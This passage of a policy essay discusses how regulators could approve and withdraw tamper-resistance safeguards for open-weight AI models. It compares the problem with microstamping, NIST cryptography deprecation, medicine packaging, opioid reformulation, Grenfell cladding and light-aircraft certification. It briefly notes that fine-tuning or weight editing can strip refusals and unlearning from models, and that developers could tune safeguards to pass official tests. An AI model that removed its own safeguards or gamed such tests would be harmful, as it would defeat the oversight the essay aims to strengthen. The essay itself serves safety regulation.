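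The law set the wrong condition for taking effect. The requirement would apply once the state's Department of Justice certified that more than one manufacturer could use the technology free of patent restrictions, but the department didn't have to certify that the technology worked in mass-produced guns.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2007 | The governor signs the law |
| May 2013 | The state certifies that patents no longer stand in the way, and the requirement takes effect |
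| June 2018 | The California Supreme Court rules that courts can't strike down the law on the ground that nobody can comply with it |
| August 2018 | A federal appeals court upholds the requirement against a constitutional challenge |
| March 2023 | A federal trial judge blocks it as a probable violation of the right to bear arms |
| September 2023 | The governor signs a second law, aimed at gun dealers |
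| January 2028 | Dealers may no longer sell new semiautomatic pistols without microstamping, if the state has found the technology viable |

Manufacturers did not adopt microstamping. They said it was unworkable, while supporters of the law said the industry was simply refusing. The requirement kept new semiautomatic designs off the roster for about a decade. Dealers continued to sell older models, which were exempt, and no microstamped pistols went on sale.

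The 2007 law also let the attorney general approve another method that was at least as reliable, but that clause was useless without such a method. The 2018 state ruling matters most for anyone drafting a safeguard mandate. A developer who can't comply may have a defense in a particular case, but it shouldn't expect a court to remove the requirement. The second law at least requires an assessment of whether the technology is viable before the duty begins. If California keeps to its schedule, the duty will begin more than twenty years after the state first required microstamping.

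### Why safeguards need a quicker procedure

Cryptographers often get a warning before an algorithm is broken in practice. The practical attack on SHA-1 came twelve years after the theoretical one, partly because algorithms start with a very large security margin. Each extra bit of security strength doubles the attacker's work, so when NIST raised the minimum for federal agencies from 80 to 112 bits in 2014, it multiplied that work by 2³², or about 4 billion.

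Model safeguards have no such margin. The published attacks on unlearning already worked and needed only a few minutes of fine-tuning. A "deprecated" stage would have allowed several more years of releases with a safeguard that anyone could remove. If a technique is a developer's main justification for releasing a model, its label should go straight from "acceptable" to "disallowed".

A softer label could still suit a technique that has become less effective but is still useful. Suppose attackers found a way to halve the effort needed to undo data filtering. A regulator might stop treating a filter as sufficient but encourage developers to keep using it alongside another safeguard, because banning it would make later models easier to misuse.

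Withdrawal protects only those later models. For copies already downloaded, the regulator can only decide what to assume about them. Barker and Roginsky (2024), in a draft revision of the NIST list, say that software should by default treat information protected by a legacy-use algorithm as no safer than unprotected information. They add that restricting decryption by authorised users does little good, since an adversary can break weak encryption whether or not the owner has opened the file. A regulator should similarly assume that a published model whose safeguard has failed has no safeguard. It can ask hosting sites to stop distributing the model, which may slow its spread.

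That assumption causes trouble for a rule that compares each new model with the most dangerous one already available. Suppose that at release a filtered model scored 40 on a hazard test after tampering, and a new attack later raises that score to 60. The most dangerous available model now scores 60, so the rule would let every other developer release a model that is just as dangerous. This is another reason to keep an absolute threshold alongside the comparison.

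The regulator also has to know which models a failure affects. The June executive order calls for guidance on a "cryptographic bill of materials", a machine-checkable list of the cryptography in a product. Developers could file something similar for each release, naming the safeguard, its version and the data or classifier behind it. If a particular filter failed, the regulator could then find every model that relied on it, published or unreleased.

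Unreleased models raise a hard question of timing. A developer might filter its data with an approved classifier, spend months and millions of dollars on training, and learn just before release that somebody has beaten the filter. NIST let existing applications keep Triple DES for a while, and developers would ask for the same treatment. But published weights, unlike an encryption method, can't be replaced later, so compliance should depend on the technique's status on the day of release. The developer would not lose its whole investment, since it could offer the model as a hosted service, or publish it if a tampering test showed that it stays below the danger level anyway.

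### Four ways to end an approval

A rule can provide for withdrawal in at least four ways.

| Provision | What starts the withdrawal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset date | The calendar | A broken method stays approved until the date, and a sound one may lapse |
| List kept outside the statute | A decision by the regulator | The regulator may not act |
| Duty to report breaks | Somebody's discovery | A report changes nothing until someone acts on it |
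| Automatic suspension | A second team reproduces the failure | False alarms, and disputes over what counts as a failure |

Their speed matters because every release made during the delay is permanent:

releases under a failed technique = releases per year × years from failure to withdrawal

Suppose, using invented figures, that developers publish 20 models a year that rely on one technique, and its approval expires after two years. If the technique fails at a random moment in that period, the approval has on average one year left, so developers publish 20 models with a broken safeguard. If a second team reproduces the failure within three months and the approval is suspended a month later, developers publish about seven. Under the hypothetical unlearning rule of July 2024, a replicated failure could have led to suspension that October, 21 months before the first review.

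Sunset dates work best for decline that people can foresee. NIST announced plans in 2005 to move beyond 80-bit strength (Roginsky and Vassilev, 2015), and has long planned a move to 128 bits in 2030, because computers were expected to get faster. Nobody can schedule a date around an unexpected attack, but a sunset date does ensure that someone reviews the evidence again. The rule must also state what happens on expiry. If the developer's duty to use the technique lapses, models may be released with no safeguard. Nobody can release anything if the permission to release models with that technique lapses instead, much as California's roster stopped admitting new pistols.

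If the list of accepted techniques is kept outside the statute, a regulator can act in days, but it can also do nothing. NIST acted within days against Dual_EC_DRBG in September 2013, after six years of inaction. The EU Code's "state-of-the-art" wording avoids the need for a list, but without one there is no set date on which a method stops qualifying.

A duty to report helps because developers will often be the first to learn that their own safeguard has failed, and they have a reason to keep quiet. In ordinary software, the finder usually withholds the details while the vendor writes a patch. Published weights can't be patched this way, so secrecy can only slow attackers down while the regulator stops further releases. The report should therefore go to the regulator immediately. The regulator could then suspend the technique without publishing the attack, much as US officials urged a faster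 switch this month without naming the weak algorithms. Affected developers would need to see the attack in confidence so that they could contest the decision or repair the method.

Automatic suspension depends on a careful definition of failure. A sensible definition would count only attacks that would make a model fail the official tampering test. The models attacked should be close in size to those the rule covers, because a filter that fails on a small model may work on a large one. The regulator should choose the second team, so that a company can't use a friendly team to get a rival's method suspended.

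The regulator should suspend a technique before holding a hearing, which can follow within weeks. Suspending a sound technique by mistake would delay some releases and cost their developers money, but leaving a broken one in place for those weeks could put dangerous weights permanently in circulation. To reduce the risk that two laboratories halt an industry by mistake, the rule can suspend only the technique's presumption of compliance, so that developers can still show by testing that their own models are safe.

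These provisions work better together than separately. Reports and outside attacks would supply the evidence, a replicated failure would suspend the technique's listing, and the regulator would decide whether to restore it. A sunset date would cover techniques that nobody had attacked.

### Retiring a test

A regulator that avoids naming techniques still has to withdraw outdated tests. A test made up only of fine-tuning attacks was out of date once Kuo and colleagues had removed refusals by editing a model. Public test questions also become less useful over time.

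NIST's labels transfer fairly well to tests. When a serious new attack appears, the old version of the test would become disallowed for new releases, and developers with unreleased models would run the new attack before publishing them. Retired versions would keep a legacy use, since researchers need the same test to compare this year's models with those of three years ago. Each certificate would have to name the test version so that readers don't assume a pass from 2026 is as strong as one from 2029.

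Replacing a test is simpler than replacing a technique in one respect, because the regulator adds an attack and doesn't have to find a new safeguard. Developers have to find the safeguard instead, and a company could begin training under one version of the test and finish under a stricter one. The regulator can reduce the surprise by announcing increases in the attack budget years ahead, as NIST did with key strengths, and making sudden changes only for new kinds of attack. It still can't promise that a method that would pass the test when training starts will pass when training ends.

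## How regulators of medicines, buildings and aircraft chose

Regulators in other fields have been choosing for decades between requiring results and requiring particular techniques. The most useful comparisons for open-weight models are the rules for medicine bottles, opioid painkillers, building cladding and light aircraft. People try to defeat the protections on medicine bottles and opioid painkillers, as they do with model safeguards. The rules for cladding and light aircraft show what can happen when regulators let industry choose the method.

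### When a performance rule works

In 2002, officials from a dozen US agencies met researchers in Washington to discuss when performance rules work. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) summarises the discussion. The main condition is that the regulator can specify, measure and monitor the result at a cost it can afford. An instrument in a chimney can measure pollution continuously, but nuclear meltdowns are so rare that regulators have to predict a plant's safety with computer models. A company that builds such a model may interpret it in its own favour without meaning to deceive anyone, which one participant called "legitimate self-delusion".

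The participants raised several other considerations:

- **The link to harm.** To set a sensible limit, a regulator needs to know how the measured quantity affects the harm it wants to prevent.
- **The cost of a mistake.** A prescribed design may be better when the risk is high and existing technology is known to work well.
- **The firms.** Small companies may prefer instructions, because finding their own way to comply costs money.
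- **The inspectors.** People used to ticking off equipment find it hard to judge results, and some participants thought the change could take a generation.

Open-weight models don't fit these conditions well. Testers can measure a model's score after an attack, but they can only predict whether its safeguard will survive the next few years, so a tampering test is more like the reactor model than the instrument in the chimney. A biological attack could be catastrophic, which favours prescribing a technique, but nobody has one that works well enough to prescribe with confidence. Workshop participants warned that a prescriptive rule can be a "fig leaf" over uncertainty, since the regulator may never have examined how well the prescribed method performs.

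A regulator can also require both a technique and a performance test. The US Federal Railroad Administration tells manufacturers to build passenger trains so that parts of each car absorb some of the force of a collision, and sets how much they must absorb in a crash test. It can do so because engineers know which design works and a crash test imitates a real crash fairly closely.

The products in the four cases also differ in how far the damage from one failure spreads and what a regulator can do about it afterwards.

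| Product | What it has to withstand | Reach of one failure | Remedy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine bottle | A curious child | One household | Better caps on later bottles |
| Opioid tablet | A person who wants the drug faster | Mostly one person, though shared needles spread disease | Withdrawal from sale |
| Wall cladding | Fire | One building | Removal and replacement |
| Light aircraft | Weather, wear and pilots' mistakes | One aircraft and anyone it hits | Compulsory repairs or grounding |
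| Open-weight model | Skilled people who share their methods | Anyone who gets the altered copy | None for copies already downloaded |

### Medicine bottles: children try, then adults

The Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970 covers medicines and other dangerous household products in the United States. It calls for packaging that young children find significantly difficult to open and normal adults don't find difficult to use. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Poison prevention packaging standards* (2015) sets pass marks for both requirements, and its *Testing procedure for special packaging* (2015) specifies who must test the package and how.

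| Who tries | What they do | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 42 to 51 months | Try to open the package for five minutes | At least 85% fail |
| The same children | Watch an adult open one, then try for five more minutes | At least 80% have still not opened it |
| Adults aged 50 to 70 | Open one package within five minutes, then open and close an identical one within a minute | At least 90% succeed |

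The children work in pairs somewhere familiar, such as their nursery school. They can talk, copy each other, and bang the package on the floor. If a pair hasn't tried using their teeth, the tester tells them before the second attempt that they may. So the test covers both children who have seen how the package opens and children who haven't, and the pass mark allows for the difference.

The procedure also accounts for chance. A manufacturer starts by testing the package on 50 children. It passes if no more than five open it within ten minutes, and no more than three of those in the first five minutes. It fails if at least 15 open it within ten minutes or at least 11 in the first five. If the result falls in between, the manufacturer tests another 50 children at a time, up to a total of 200, of whom no more than 40 may open it. A package that one child in five could open would have at most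 about a 5% chance of passing on the first 50 children. Manufacturers therefore pay for the larger tests only when a package is neither very good nor very bad.

The first version of the test was seriously flawed because it passed packages that many adults found difficult to use. It gave 100 adults aged 18 to 45 five minutes each to open and close one package. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) reported that 22% to 64% of 800 people in that age group, depending on the type of package, had difficulty using typical packages that passed the test. In a separate survey of about 3,000 consumers, 313 had left a child-resistant cap off (42% of them because of difficulty using it), 389 had moved the contents to another container (43% for that reason) and 232 had swapped the cap for an ordinary one (59%).

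In one study of children who had swallowed medicine by accident, 17% of the medicines came in child-resistant packaging that somebody had not closed properly or had replaced. The agency therefore added the older adults and the one-minute limit to its test. It had first announced its concerns in January 1983, but manufacturers did not have to pass the new adult test until January 1998. A test of model safeguards that took 15 years to correct would be useless for most of that time.

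The packaging seems to have saved lives. Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the agency, estimated in 1996 that it had prevented about 460 deaths of young children from prescription drugs between 1974 and 1992. But in 1984 the economist Kip Viscusi had found no such benefit for aspirin, and he suspected that safer caps had made parents less careful.

The bottle rule meets the main condition for a performance rule almost perfectly, because the regulator can measure the result directly in a few hundred short sessions with the people it wants to stop and the people it wants to help. The rule also supports setting two pass marks for a model. The performance test for open weights already needs a minimum usefulness for the *attacked* model, so that testers don't count wrecked copies. The bottle rule suggests a separate minimum for the *released* model, such as the share of ordinary biology questions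 it must still answer.

A failure rate means something different for a child-resistant cap than for a model safeguard. If 20% of children can open a bottle, the other 80% are still protected, because a child who succeeds doesn't open anyone else's bottle. But if one attacker in five can strip a model's safeguard, that attacker can publish the result for the other four to use. A percentage is therefore a reasonable pass mark for a cap, but a model needs the stricter rule that no attack within the budget succeeds. The agency can also use the same test for years, because four-year-olds don't get better at opening caps from one decade to the next, whereas a tampering test goes out of date whenever someone publishes a better attack.

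### Opioid tablets: attackers who change their methods

People who misuse prescription painkillers are a closer match for people who attack models, because both groups adapt and exchange techniques. Many opioid tablets release their drug over several hours. Crushing one can release the whole dose at once, and the powder can be snorted or dissolved and injected. Manufacturers responded with tablets that are hard to crush, that turn to gel in liquid, or that contain a second drug that blocks the opioid's effect if someone tampers with the tablet.

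In FDA's *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015), the US Food and Drug Administration advised companies on how to show that such a tablet works. The guidance isn't binding. It recommends three kinds of study before a product goes on sale:

1. **Laboratory manipulation.** Chemists try to defeat the tablet with household tools, heat, cold and common solvents, and record how much effort it takes. Once a simple method works, they needn't try harder ones.
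2. **Blood levels.** Volunteers take the intact and the manipulated product, and researchers measure how much of the drug reaches the blood and how fast.
3. **Human trials.** Experienced recreational users compare the manipulated product with an ordinary version and a placebo, without knowing which is which.

The FDA also suggests asking people who misuse opioids how they would get around a new tablet's protections against misuse. Testers of model safeguards could similarly hire people who strip refusals from open models as a hobby.

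In the human trials, users rate how much they like the drug at that moment on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral. Let *μ*_C be the average peak rating for the ordinary version and *μ*_T the average for the new tablet after manipulation. The company has to show, with statistical confidence, that:

*μ*_C − *μ*_T > *δ* × (*μ*_C − 50)

The company chooses *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, before the trial. If the ordinary version scores 85 and *δ* is 0.3, the new tablet has to score below 74.5, a drop of more than 10.5 points. With a *δ* of 0.1, the drop would only have to exceed 3.5 points. The FDA declined to set an absolute size of effect, arguing that products would keep improving and that it should judge each against what was on the market. This is defensible in a young field, but outsiders cannot tell what counts as a pass. The phrase "sufficiently robust" in the EU's Code has the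 same weakness.

Even when a product succeeds in these trials, the FDA requires companies that want to describe it as abuse-deterrent to study what happens after it goes on sale, because a tablet can do well in a laboratory without reducing addiction, overdoses or deaths.

In August 2010, Purdue Pharma replaced its original OxyContin with a version that was harder to crush. Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, found that opioid consumption stopped rising that month and heroin deaths began to climb the next month. Heroin deaths rose more where heroin and opioids had already been easier to get. They estimated that one heroin death replaced each opioid death the new tablet prevented. They inferred this from timing and regional differences, so other changes in the heroin market could explain part of the increase, but the regional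 pattern makes coincidence unlikely to explain all of it.

The FDA's advisers reviewed Purdue's own studies of reformulated OxyContin in September 2020. They voted 20 to 7 that the new version had meaningfully reduced snorting and injection, according to Fierce Pharma's *Purdue Pharma's reformulated OxyContin may not curb opioid abuse, FDA panel says*. But most did not think it had reduced overall opioid abuse or overdoses, The Hospitalist (2020) reported. People could still swallow the tablets whole, which was the most common form of abuse, and no deterrent technology had been shown to prevent it.

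Reformulating Opana ER to deter abuse probably made things worse. In 2012, Endo Pharmaceuticals introduced a version meant to resist both snorting and injection. FDA (2017) concluded from data on its use that people had shifted substantially from snorting the drug to injecting it. Injection was linked to an outbreak of HIV and hepatitis C and to cases of a serious blood disorder. In March 2017, the FDA's advisers voted 18 to 8 that the drug's benefits no longer outweighed its risks, and in June the agency asked Endo to stop selling it. The FDA had never before sought to remove an opioid painkiller from sale because of the consequences of abuse. Endo agreed in July (Brennan, 2017, *Endo Pulls Opioid From US Market at FDA's Request*).

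The FDA had approved the new Opana ER for sale but refused to let Endo label it as abuse-deterrent, because the data did not suggest a meaningful reduction in abuse. Endo's sales staff still told doctors that it resisted tampering and crushing. *Opioid Maker Endo Health Solutions to Pay $1.1B, Forfeit $450M* (Commins, 2024) reports that the company pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug between April 2012 and May 2013 and agreed to pay $1.086 billion in fines and forfeit another $450 million. Restricting a company's claims made sense for a medicine, since doctors read labels when they choose what to prescribe. It would do much less for an open-weight model, because the people regulators worry about don't care about its label.

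Both shifts have counterparts in attacks on models. Opana users kept the product but changed their method, as Kuo and colleagues did when they edited a model's weights instead of fine-tuning it. OxyContin users changed the product, as an attacker can by downloading another developer's model. The second shift matters more to a regulator. A safeguard on one model can work as the developer promised and still prevent very little harm if attackers can download an equally capable model without one. This is a reason for a government to apply a rule to every model above a certain capability, including foreign models where it can, and to claim only a modest benefit where it can't.

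The first kind of shift is less worrying for models than it was for Opana. Injecting a drug is more dangerous than snorting it, but an attacker who removes a model's refusals by editing makes it no more dangerous than one who removes them by training.

Opioids are easier to regulate than models for two reasons. Someone who gets around a tablet's safeguard gets one dose and has to start again with the next, so a safeguard that takes an hour to defeat takes an hour every time. The FDA could also see the harm, because hospitals and coroners count overdoses, though it still took five years to act on Opana ER. A government that waited for evidence of real biological attacks before withdrawing a model safeguard would act only after the harm it wanted to prevent had occurred.

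### Cladding in England: a test that manufacturers learned to pass

On 14 June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in London, killed 72 people. It spread up the outside of the building through panels that the owners had added in a recent refurbishment. Each panel was two thin sheets of aluminium around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely.

English law set a performance requirement for such walls, which had to "adequately resist the spread of fire" given the building's height, use and position. Official guidance at the time offered several ways to comply on tall buildings. One was to choose each material according to its fire rating. Another was to test the complete wall at large scale using BS 8414, a method in which technicians build a section of wall more than eight metres high and light a large timber fire in an opening at its base. The wall fails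 if the temperature five metres above the opening rises by more than 600°C for at least 30 seconds within the first 15 minutes.

A large-scale test is slow and expensive, and it covers only the exact wall tested. Industry therefore widely used a third route, the desktop assessment, in which an expert compared an untested wall with tested ones and gave a written opinion that it would pass. This was the self-delusion that participants at the Washington workshop had worried about, since the builder who wanted a favourable opinion also paid for it.

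After the fire, the government had seven combinations of panel and insulation tested.

| Core of the panel | With plastic foam insulation | With stone wool insulation |
|---|---|---|
| Polyethylene | Fail | Fail |
| Fire-retardant plastic | Fail (two types of foam) | Pass |
| Mostly mineral, hardly combustible | Pass | Pass |

The middle row shows why desktop assessments could be risky. The same panel passed with one kind of insulation and failed with another, so a pass in one wall was weak evidence that a different wall containing the same panel would pass. Nobody had tested Grenfell's wall as a whole before the fire.

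The Grenfell Tower Inquiry published its final report in September 2024. It accused the manufacturers of the panels and insulation of "systematic dishonesty", and found that they had manipulated tests and misled their customers. Three companies did so in different ways:

- **Celotex**, which made most of the insulation, failed a large-scale test in early 2014. It passed a second after fitting fire-resistant boards near the temperature sensors, and left the boards out of its description of the wall. The Inquiry found that the Building Research Establishment, the laboratory that ran the test, was complicit.
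- **Kingspan** sold another insulation product for years on the strength of a 2005 test on one particular wall, even though it had since changed the product.
- **Arconic**, which made the panels, concealed test results showing that they burned much worse when folded into box shapes than when riveted flat.

The Inquiry also criticised the government, which had known since a large-scale test in 2001 that panels of this kind burned violently, but had kept the result confidential and had not changed its guidance.

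A test of model safeguards could fail in each of these ways. Celotex's boards resemble a safeguard tuned to the attacks on an official list. A developer would repeat Kingspan's conduct if it tested a model, trained it further and published the new version under the original certificate. This problem is easy to solve for models, though not for walls, because a regulator can record a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested weights and anyone can check a download against it. Desktop assessments correspond to a developer's argument that a large model will behave like a small one it has tested. Experiments on filtering give some reason to accept that argument, but not enough to justify a release.

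In May 2018, an official review by the engineer Judith Hackitt recommended keeping a system based on results, with clearer responsibility and stronger oversight. The government said the same day that it would consult on a ban, and from 21 December 2018 it prohibited combustible materials in the external walls of new blocks of flats, hospitals, care homes and student housing with a floor at least 18 metres above the ground. Most materials in those walls must now have one of the top two European fire ratings, even if the whole wall would pass a large-scale test.

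The ban was close to the ideal case for prescription. The possible harm was severe, builders already had affordable materials that hardly burn, and an inspector could check a material more easily than the behaviour of a complete wall. The ban still relies on tests, since a laboratory has to rate each material, but these tests measure a simpler property that is harder to manipulate. Architects who wanted to build tall timber buildings objected, with some justification, that the ban excluded walls that might be safe.

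A filtering mandate lacks the main advantage of the cladding ban, although it looks like the obvious equivalent. Stone wool will remain non-combustible, whereas a filtered model can regain what it lost if an attacker finds the right texts. The nearest equivalent is to judge a model by what it can do with every safeguard removed, and to withhold the weights if those capabilities are too dangerous. That would be as blunt as the cladding ban, and would also stop some releases that might have been safe. England has also had to find and repair thousands of existing buildings with dangerous cladding, at enormous cost, and the work was still unfinished years after the fire. Those repairs are at least possible because buildings stay in place and have owners.

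### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand had a similar failure involving water rather than fire. Its Building Act 1991 replaced detailed local rules with a national performance code. The code was meant to let builders use cheaper methods, and it did.

From the mid-1990s, many new homes in New Zealand began to leak and rot, especially those clad in artificial stucco. Reports in 2002 and 2003 estimated that up to 18,000 homes were affected (May 2004, *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*). In 2009, PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that the number was 42,000, at a cost of NZ$11.3 billion. Several large builders in Auckland went into receivership, and many private building certifiers could no longer get the insurance they needed to operate.

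In The Regulatory Review, Bennear and Coglianese attribute the crisis to a gap in the code, which required buildings to be stable and durable but not weatherproof. According to May's account of the official investigation, the code did have requirements on moisture from outside, but they lacked detail, and it had no objective about providing shelter. In both accounts, the regulator failed to specify the result it wanted. A tampering test limited to fine-tuning would leave a similar gap.

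The weak checks did at least as much damage. May describes four of them:

- The Act did not specify any inspections while a building was going up.
- Builders could choose between the local authority and a private certifier, and local authorities had to accept the certifier's verdict.
- Neither authorities nor certifiers could judge how well new cladding systems would perform, and the national agency gave them little guidance.
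- Local authorities often went easy on developers in order to attract construction, so developers could pick a lenient district.

May calls the result a race to the bottom. A builder only had to find someone who would approve an unfamiliar wall without knowing whether it worked, so nobody needed to falsify a test. The same could happen with models if one country accepted certificates that another had issued on easier terms. The outside auditors that six US companies have promised to hire may be in a similar position to the New Zealand certifiers, with a customer to please and no agreed test to apply.

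Performance rules were not to blame for everything that went wrong. From the late 1990s, builders could also frame houses with untreated timber, which rots much faster once it gets wet, and a prescriptive code could have allowed this too. Both official inquiries supported keeping the performance-based approach. A new Building Act in 2004 kept it but added closer supervision of the people who approve buildings. England and New Zealand therefore drew different lessons from failures with similar causes. One reason may be that England could name the materials it wanted builders to stop using, while rain can get in through many different faults in design and workmanship.

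### Light aircraft: the law states the result

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made the opposite change to England's, so far without a comparable failure. Part 23 of its regulations covers the design of aeroplanes that weigh up to 19,000 pounds at take-off and carry up to 19 passengers. By the 2010s it contained decades of detailed specifications, many written for older designs, and manufacturers complained that certifying new safety equipment cost more than it was worth. The FAA's rewrite of Part 23 took effect on 30 August 2017.

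The rules on spins illustrate the change. A spin is a spiralling fall after a wing loses lift, and it kills pilots who are too close to the ground to recover. The old rule required most single-engine aeroplanes to recover from a one-turn spin within one further turn, but an aeroplane could meet it and still enter a spin easily at low altitude. Under the new rule, such an aeroplane must not have a tendency to depart inadvertently from controlled flight. This addresses the danger more directly and lets a manufacturer rely on a warning system or automatic controls.

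The new Part 23 is also very vague, or "loosely specified" in Coglianese and Nash's terms. They give the example of a loose rule that plants near a railway must not "obstruct visibility", compared with a tight rule that they must stay three feet from the track. Part 23's precise numbers have moved into technical standards. Most of these are written by a committee of manufacturers, regulators and other specialists at ASTM International, a private standards body. In May 2018 the FAA accepted 63 ways of showing compliance based on ASTM's work, some with the FAA's own amendments. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, considers it a key benefit that these means of compliance can adapt over time.

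The FAA's system resembles New Zealand's in form, since both combine broad objectives in law with accepted solutions outside it, but they differ in who decides whether an unfamiliar method is good enough. A manufacturer that doesn't want to use an ASTM standard can propose another method, but the FAA itself has to accept it, and has to approve the design before anyone can sell the aeroplane. A New Zealand builder needed only a private certifier's approval. For open-weight models, this suggests that a broadly worded law is tolerable if one competent agency has to accept each test in advance and approve each release, but dangerous if developers can choose among certifiers.

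Besides recommended designs, the FAA's list includes many standards that describe how to test or analyse an aeroplane. These standards resemble guidance that lists the attacks a model must withstand.

There is little evidence yet on whether the new Part 23 has made flying safer. Most light aircraft in the United States are decades old and were certified under earlier rules, so accident statistics will reflect the change only slowly. Supporters can claim at most that the system lets new equipment into use faster without any obvious loss of safety.

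An AI version of this system would also start with far less knowledge. ASTM's committee could draw on a century of accidents, most of which investigators had examined in detail. A committee on tampering would have only a few years of experiments, and later attacks have overturned many of their results. Its members would include some of the few companies the rule would bind, and those companies might prefer an easy test. Aircraft manufacturers have the same temptation, but their customers want the aircraft to be safe because they fly in it, while the people a model's safeguard is supposed to stop want it to fail.

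The FAA can also correct mistakes after it approves an aircraft. When it finds a dangerous defect, it issues an airworthiness directive, which requires every owner of that type to inspect or repair the aircraft. It can identify the owners because every aircraft is registered. The FAA can therefore reasonably accept a new method on good but incomplete evidence and fix whatever the evidence missed. A regulator of open-weight models has no register of the people who download them and no power over most of those people, so it should require stronger evidence before release than the FAA needs.
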